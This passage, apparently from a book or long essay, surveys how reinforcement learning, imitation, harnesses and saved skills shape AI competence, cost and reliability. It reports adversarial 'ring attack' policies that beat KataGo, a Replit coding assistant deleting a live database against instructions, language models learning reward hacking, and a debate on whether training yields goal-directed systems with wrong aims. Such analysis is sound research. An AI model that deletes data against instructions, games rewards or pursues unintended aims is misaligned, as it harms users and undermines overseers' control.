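Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for agents that work over many turns. Their trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts increased, probably because small changes at each step multiply over a long task. If training makes each of 40 suitable steps three times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 3⁴⁰ times as likely, or about 12 billion billion times. On command-line tasks, the original model assigned only somewhat lower probabilities to the trained model's individual commands than to its own, but it was far less likely to produce the trained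 model's complete successful runs.

### Combining two skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that Yue and colleagues had tested models on problems that offered little new to learn. They invented a task that no model could have met in pretraining. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate characters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angle quotes. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", while the reverse order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

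In the first stage of the experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned each function separately from worked examples. In the second stage, it saw only the functions' names and got a reward for producing the right final string. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others.

| Practice in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
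|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | up to about 70% | about 30% | about 15% |

The model that practised only single functions got about 90% of those right. If combining functions required no further skill, it should have solved roughly 81% of pairs (0.9²) and 73% of triples. It solved far fewer, so it lacked the ability to combine them. Practice on pairs taught that ability and also helped with longer chains, but fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs improved accuracy on triples by less than one percentage point.

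The ability to combine steps also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that knew the basic steps of Countdown but had practised combining steps only on strings solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions in more complex arrangements and also found that reinforcement learning helped with combinations of different depths.

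In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a model answering questions about invented people. The full task combined two skills, recalling facts from the training data and reading facts that appeared only in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of an editor's business partner, where the prompt names the editor and the model has to remember the rest.

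| Fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning | Familiar kinds of question | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the two component skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| On the full task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning on the full task was much better for familiar questions but worse for unfamiliar relations. Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 12,800 full questions. The model that had learned both component skills nearly doubled all three of its scores. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less, as did models that had trained on a little of the full task and started with scores similar to those of the model with both skills.

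After reinforcement learning, the model with both skills also outperformed its earlier version at up to 512 attempts per question. For the model fine-tuned on the full task, this advantage had almost disappeared by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new combinations of skills if the model has already learned each skill, and otherwise only makes existing behaviour more likely.

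### The first success again

Other studies limit this conclusion. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often solved over 69% of the problems for each skill but failed most problems that required two skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could do every part of a problem improved from reinforcement learning on three- to five-part problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples.

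Qu proposes that the outcome depends on what the model can do just before reinforcement learning starts. The framework measures how often the model produces a complete, correct solution and how well it carries out each part when told which part to do.

If a model already produces complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model can do the parts of a task but rarely puts them together, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them, as in the experiments by Yuan and Cheng, provided that some attempts succeed. If the model can't do the parts, it usually needs examples first.

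Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 72914 gives 29147 and then 59147. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights:

| Training before reinforcement learning | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
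|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |

The second row shows the same problem as the cart's walled path. The model performed each operation perfectly but never completed a combination, so no attempt earned a reward and reinforcement learning had no effect. With 100 examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning improved both the first attempt and the results over 64 attempts. With 300, the model could solve most problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which then improved the first attempt more than the results over 64.

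One of Google's Gemma models seemed to be an exception. After learning F and G separately, it failed in all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 47.6%. Qu then checked the training problems and found that the model had already solved six out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. Whether the result counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, but a solution that comes up once in 21,000 attempts is no use to someone who needs a failing test fixed today.

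The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that a model must learn the components first. This model had never practised G alone and failed almost every separate test of G, but it had evidently learned to use G in combinations. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the parts improves predictions beyond knowing how often a model produces complete solutions. But Cheng's models with similar starting scores improved by very different amounts, so the success rate can't fully explain the improvement either. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks, and nobody has shown that the framework predicts results for a large coding agent.

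Combining learned skills has limits. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned to solve larger puzzles and use forms of expression they hadn't seen before. They learned expressions that divide the work evenly before those that require a long chain of dependent steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that learned to write simulations of moving objects could combine familiar effects, such as gravity and a moving box, but its score stayed close to zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

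This favours training coding agents on complete repairs. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends multi-step tasks over drills in single skills, because practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while the reverse was less reliable. Partial credit can help if complete successes are too rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a score for how close the model's output was to a target text radically changed how the model learned. Computing that score required the target text. A coding agent can get partial credit for each test it passes, although this also rewards repairs that will never lead to a full solution.

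### When prediction copies the wrong habit

Reinforcement learning can be very useful even if it only makes existing behaviour more common. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task called parity. The model receives a list of values, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Changing any one value reverses the answer, so a model that uses only 49 of 50 values does no better than guessing.

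The training text contains both long and short solutions. The long ones give the running product after each value, so for the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 they give +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. The long solutions are easy to learn because each step uses only the previous product and one new value. The short ones give only the final answer and are practically impossible to learn for long lists.

Suppose a quarter of the solutions are long. A model that predicts this text well writes a long solution a quarter of the time and gets it right. The rest of the time it guesses with a short answer and is right half the time, so its overall success rate is 62.5%. If it always picks the most likely next token, it always writes short answers, and its success rate falls to 50%. In the experiments, this rate didn't improve even after training on 12.8 million sequences with 50 values each.

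The most likely token leads to a long solution only if more than a third of the training solutions are long. Every long solution starts by repeating the first value in the list, and half of the short ones happen to start with the same value. The model then has to choose between continuing and stopping. If p is the share of long solutions, continuing is more likely when

p > (1 − p) / 2, which means p > 1/3

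Reinforcement learning can quickly push the share of long solutions above this threshold. In the simplest version, the model writes solutions and then trains only on those with the right answer. All of its long solutions are correct, but only half of its short ones are, so the ratio of long to short doubles with each round. The share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and then 84%. After the first round, a model that always picks the most likely token already writes long solutions. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction of the training used for prediction. However, starting reinforcement learning too early could fail, presumably because the model hadn't yet learned the long method well enough.

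Something similar may happen with programming. Web pages often show a corrected line of code without the investigation that led to it, so a model trained to predict them learns to offer a fix without investigating. If the model passes more tests when it investigates first, reinforcement learning makes it investigate more often. The parity result depends on the training text containing at least some good long solutions.

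### Rewarding correct predictions

Two projects have tried to apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text, which would provide far more practice than problems with known answers. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement pre-training. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes out its reasoning and predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. If the model has read an explanation of the parcel program as far as "so the result has to be rounded", the correct prediction might be "up".

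"Reinforcement Pre-Training", despite its name, started with a model that had already learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1. The model was trained to reason before predicting each token in mathematical text, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. Before this training, it predicted 3.3% of tokens correctly with reasoning and 41.6% without on the easiest of three test sets. Afterward, it predicted 45.1% correctly with reasoning. It was also a slightly better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning, with a final score of 58.3% compared with 52.7% without the extra stage. That second comparison used only 200 questions, so chance may account for some of the gap.

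This practice takes a lot of computation. The model makes eight attempts at each prediction, so at 1,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, it writes 8,000 tokens to learn from one prediction. Li and colleagues instead had the model predict a whole sentence and used another model to judge whether the prediction meant the same as the original. After fine-tuning, this raised Qwen3-4B's score on a mathematics competition from 20.6% to 27.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers did about as well, at 27.6%, and using both gave 29.9%. The model also solved more of the problems within eight attempts when trained with both (53.5%) than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone (49.8%).

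The training text for this experiment included selected mathematical questions and answers, so training on web pages alone might have produced smaller gains. Both methods still reward agreement with a text, even where the text is wrong.

### One model in different harnesses

A harness can change results as much as a new stage of training. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's record of earlier steps. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score is more relevant to people who can use OpenAI's features, but it doesn't show that Astra is 37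 points better than a competitor tested with the Standard harness.

In Zhu's experiments, changing a single harness setting, the turn limit, sometimes reversed whether the original or the trained model did better. The benefit of a checker's feedback also depends on the model. In Tang's chess experiments, feedback helped a weak model a lot, but a model that already played some chess did better with independent tries.

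The evidence on whether stronger models need less of a harness is mixed. Newer models on their own soon narrowed the lead of Land's elaborate system for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model in September 2026, still gained 37 points from a different harness. The need for a harness may depend on what the harness does. A better model can plan and check its own reasoning, so instructions for those may become unnecessary. But any model still needs software to run the tests, and it can't use an error message that the harness has deleted.

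### Saved procedures

Training changes a model's weights, but an agent can also keep what it has learned in a file. After finding out why a project's tests won't start, it could save a note that the database has to be running first, and a short program that starts the database and runs the tests. Developers call these saved procedures skills, and the harness adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions when a similar task comes up.

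*ReSkill* (2026) compares methods on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The small model is the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 35.0% |
| With the best method for stored skills | 57.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model | 79.2% |

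Stored skills greatly improved performance without changing the model's weights, although reinforcement learning improved it more. The benefit of skills varied between tasks. For picking up objects and putting them down in familiar settings, skills raised the success rate only from 54.7% to 61.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 93.8%.

Even a successful run can contain bad steps, so it is hard to tell which skills are worth keeping. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a skill's value shows mostly in whether it improves the agent's later work. Its method has the agent do the same task with the old and new versions of a skill, then rewards the model that wrote the change according to the difference in results. *Skill-R1* (2026) also uses rewards to improve skills over several rounds, without changing the model that carries out the tasks.

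A good skill can do harm if the agent uses it for the wrong task. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time without a skill, 70% with a suitable skill and 20% with an unsuitable one. The library helps only if the harness picks a suitable skill more than 60% of the time. Skills also go out of date, like the rules in R1. If 40% of a project's procedures changed every year, only 36% of the saved ones would still be right after two years. An agent that follows an outdated skill may spend its first few turns trying to start a database that the project no longer uses.

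## Cost per use and reliability compared

Saved procedures, trained policies and handwritten rules all cost something to produce and then make each use cheaper. The total cost of n uses is

F + n·c

where F is the one-time cost and c is the cost per use. Suppose a search needs no preparation and costs 1 dollar a time, while a trained policy costs 50,000 dollars once and then 1 cent a time. They cost the same when

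n = 50,000 + 0.01n, which gives n = 50,000 / 0.99 ≈ 50,500

For 10,000 uses, the search costs $10,000 and the policy costs $50,100. For a million uses, the search costs $1 million and the policy costs $60,000. If the price of the search falls to 50 cents per use, the break-even point rises to about 102,000 uses, so a company that expects cheaper computation has a reason to delay training.

### Upkeep and shared costs

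At 10,000 uses a month, the policy pays for itself in about five months if it stays useful without retraining. If conditions change every month and each change requires 5,000 dollars of retraining, the monthly saving falls from 9,900 dollars to 4,900, and the policy takes about ten months to pay for itself. Below about 5,050 uses a month, the saving doesn't cover the retraining. These figures assume that adapting the search costs nothing, which is nearly true for the delivery cart's search when someone corrects the map.

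| Route | One-time cost | Cost per use | What a change in conditions requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand design | Engineers' and experts' time | Almost nothing | New rules, as at Digital |
| Search at the time of use | A model of the task and a way to score answers | A new search | An updated model or score |
| Search during training | Many scored attempts | One decision by the policy | New attempts |
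| Imitation | Demonstrations, and sometimes training a teacher | One decision by the policy | New demonstrations |
| Prediction | Very large, but shared by many subtasks | One answer from a large model | Often just new instructions, sometimes more training |

Pretraining is affordable because many subtasks share its cost. Suppose a general model costs 100 million dollars to train, handles 10,000 subtasks and costs 5 cents per use. Each subtask's share of the training cost is then 10,000 dollars. For a subtask with 20,000 uses, the general model costs 11,000 dollars in total, the search costs 20,000 and a specialised policy costs 50,200. The specialised policy becomes the cheapest only after a million uses. A company that rents the model doesn't have to pay its whole share in advance, so it can use the model even for a subtask that comes up twice a year.

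Failures belong in the calculation too. If a system fails with probability q and each failure costs L dollars, the total becomes

F + n·(c + q·L)

If the policy fails one more time per hundred uses than the search, and each failure costs 100 dollars, the extra failures cost 1 dollar per use, which is more than the 99 cents saved. Having a person check every answer can also cancel the saving, since two minutes of checking at 30 dollars an hour costs 1 dollar.

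### Measuring reliability

An agent's average success rate is a poor basis for estimating the consequences of its failures, because it doesn't show how they are distributed. For example, two agents can both average 80% even if one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
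|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Agent B is better if a verifier can pick out a good answer. Agent A is better for unattended work, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. A fixed program usually behaves like Agent A, so testers have to vary the input to find its failures.

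Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these differences in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 research and file-handling tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers scored the consistency of its results on a task as

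(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever they could. (Small rounding differences and the load on the servers can still change an answer.) The amount of computation also varied a lot between attempts at the same task, so c is really an average, and a budget based on a single run could be far off.

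To test whether rewording a task affected the agents' success, Rabanser and colleagues gave them five paraphrases of each task. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". The researchers divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the rate on the original wording, up to a maximum of 1. Many models lost accuracy on the paraphrases, although most coped well with simulated technical faults such as tools that stopped responding. The ratio can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. If an agent solves the first eight of ten tasks in their original wording and the last eight after rewording, it scores 1, although the results of four tasks have changed.

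The agents also reported their confidence after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 80% every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

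Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. I put less weight on this overall trend than on the separate measurements.

The consistency score drops from 1 to 0 when a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, so real progress can look like a loss of reliability. The study also used only one harness per benchmark. Still, the low pass^k results don't depend on the consistency formula, and they matter to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

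### Rare and severe failures

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents do little harm and a few are catastrophic. To calculate a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for serious ones. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1%. They therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and leave safety out of their overall reliability score. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

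Rare failures are expensive to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. This is because the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the failure rate, and it falls to 5% at about n = 3/q. At 1 dollar per test, testing would add 30,000 dollars to the 50,000 spent on training the policy, and retraining could require new tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing with the same confidence, by testing alone, that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

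### Usual and dependable success

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the length of task the model can handle to a fifth or less.

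METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough. The true ratio between the two horizons could therefore be much larger than five. Even the 80% horizon allows one failure in five, averaged over different tasks of similar length. Mythos might behave like Agent A on these tasks, like Agent B, or somewhere in between, and the horizon alone doesn't show which.

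### Beating superhuman Go programs

All of these measurements use ordinary tasks, so a system can do well on them and still have a weakness that an opponent can reliably exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, and these programs won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which it could query without seeing the weights. The program loses even to amateurs, but it won more than half its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

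In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The attack also works against other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

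*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of training games from positions that occur in the attack. For the second, the researchers put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the type of network caused the vulnerability.

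The first two defences worked well against the attackers used in training, but not against new ones:

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on attack positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
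| Nine rounds against attackers | Another variant of the ring attack | 81% | under 5% |

KataGo lost fewer of these games when it searched more, but each move took more computation. The attacker with a 90% win rate still won 42% of games when KataGo increased its search to 65,536 rounds per move. The transformer lost to ring attacks too, so convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, and think a robust Go program would probably need significant design changes.

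In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts that advantage at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", although the ring attack did so. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes Shin's winning play in the last game as careful and focused on territory, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of its weakness to the ring attack.

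### Handwritten guards

Engineers can put a handwritten guard around a learned component to check its output and block or replace certain actions. Suppose the delivery cart's floor has a staircase. The guard looks up the square the policy has chosen and stops the cart if that square is part of the staircase. If the map and position readings are right and the brakes work, the cart never enters the staircase, whatever the policy does. An engineer can prove this without understanding the policy.

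The guard has to act while a safe action is still available. A cart moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. A wet floor that halves the deceleration doubles the distance to 4 metres, so a guard set to brake 2 metres from the staircase will act too late to prevent a fall. If the policy keeps choosing the staircase, a working guard will keep the cart safely stopped at the top, but it can't make the cart deliver anything.

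A rule added to KataGo, a Go program, has the same limits. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an earlier attack that tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, when the attacker was ahead under the rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own territory. That blocks the trick but not the ring attack, which doesn't depend on passing. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six games in which the guarded network played without search, and the attacker won all six by more than 100 points.

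Guards are most useful when the forbidden action is easy to define. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An instruction is just another input to the model, which may not follow it, but software that denies the model permission to delete the database works either way. Incorrect refunds are harder to prevent. A guard can block refunds above 500 dollars, but it can't detect that a refund of 40 dollars should have been 30 unless an engineer has specified how to calculate refunds.

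### Driving records

Self-driving taxis are among the few systems with learned components that have a long public safety record. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, published figures in September 2026 for more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five cities. It reports 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers.

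Waymo calculated these figures itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. The results have also been fairly stable. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, compared with 93% and 86% in the newer figures.

Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars' safety record covers only city roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate even 270 million miles would produce only about three, too few for a precise comparison. The record also reflects the whole service, including its maps, software checks and choice of roads, so it can't be used to work out how much of the safety comes from any one method of making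 the system competent.

### Does the route predict a system's aims?

A policy might fail at random, or it might competently pursue the wrong aim. Some researchers think the second risk depends partly on how the system was trained. They expect a system that learned from human text or demonstrations to mostly reproduce what people do, and people seldom pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. They expect reinforcement learning to produce more goal-driven and less human systems, because it rewards whatever gets results. A developer who holds this view would rely on prediction and imitation as far as possible and use little reinforcement learning.

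Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, once believed this but now thinks it is wrong. He argues that highly capable systems, such as those that can carry out original research, have to overcome obstacles that nobody has met before. They can't just repeat what worked in their training data, so they must represent how actions lead to outcomes and choose actions because of those outcomes, which is what he means by goal-directedness. He accepts that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce goal-directedness in general. But if every system capable of such research must be goal-directed, knowing how one was trained doesn't help predict whether it is. He also accepts that an exact simulation of a person would have that person's goals, but says that developers aren't building one and would get a less competent system if they tried.

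Critics reply that being able to pursue goals differs from having one fixed goal in every situation. A research system might work hard on each problem it receives and have no goals between problems. Gillen answers that such a system is unstable, because goals that change with the situation interfere with each other, and a competent system would tend to notice and remove the conflict. We can only guess how strong that tendency is. Other critics doubt that the argument will matter soon, because human-level systems might already do a lot of useful research.

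There is good evidence that reward-driven training produces less humanlike behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that such training can discover strategies without human precedent, and cites AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom. KataGo's failure to detect the ring attack is just as unlike human play. But AlphaGo had the same aim in that game as Lee. Unusual methods are weak evidence of unusual aims, and neither program's great skill at Go gave it any apparent goal outside the game.

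The cheating rates of language models are more relevant evidence. The gap between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 supports the view that the route to competence matters. But the low rates of some Claude models, and the models that learned reward hacking by imitation, suggest that what the training rewarded or demonstrated matters at least as much. A student model can also inherit its teacher's habits, so training by imitation is only a weak guarantee against cheating.

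These experiments don't test Gillen's claim directly, because the claim concerns more capable systems. The strongest current agents have had pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their behaviour which effects come from ability and which from how they were trained. A better test would compare two agents that can do equally long and unfamiliar tasks, where only one agent has had reinforcement learning or learned from a model that had. If Gillen is right, both should find ways around new obstacles to their goals, and developers would have trouble building the agent without reinforcement learning unless they made it goal-directed in some other way.
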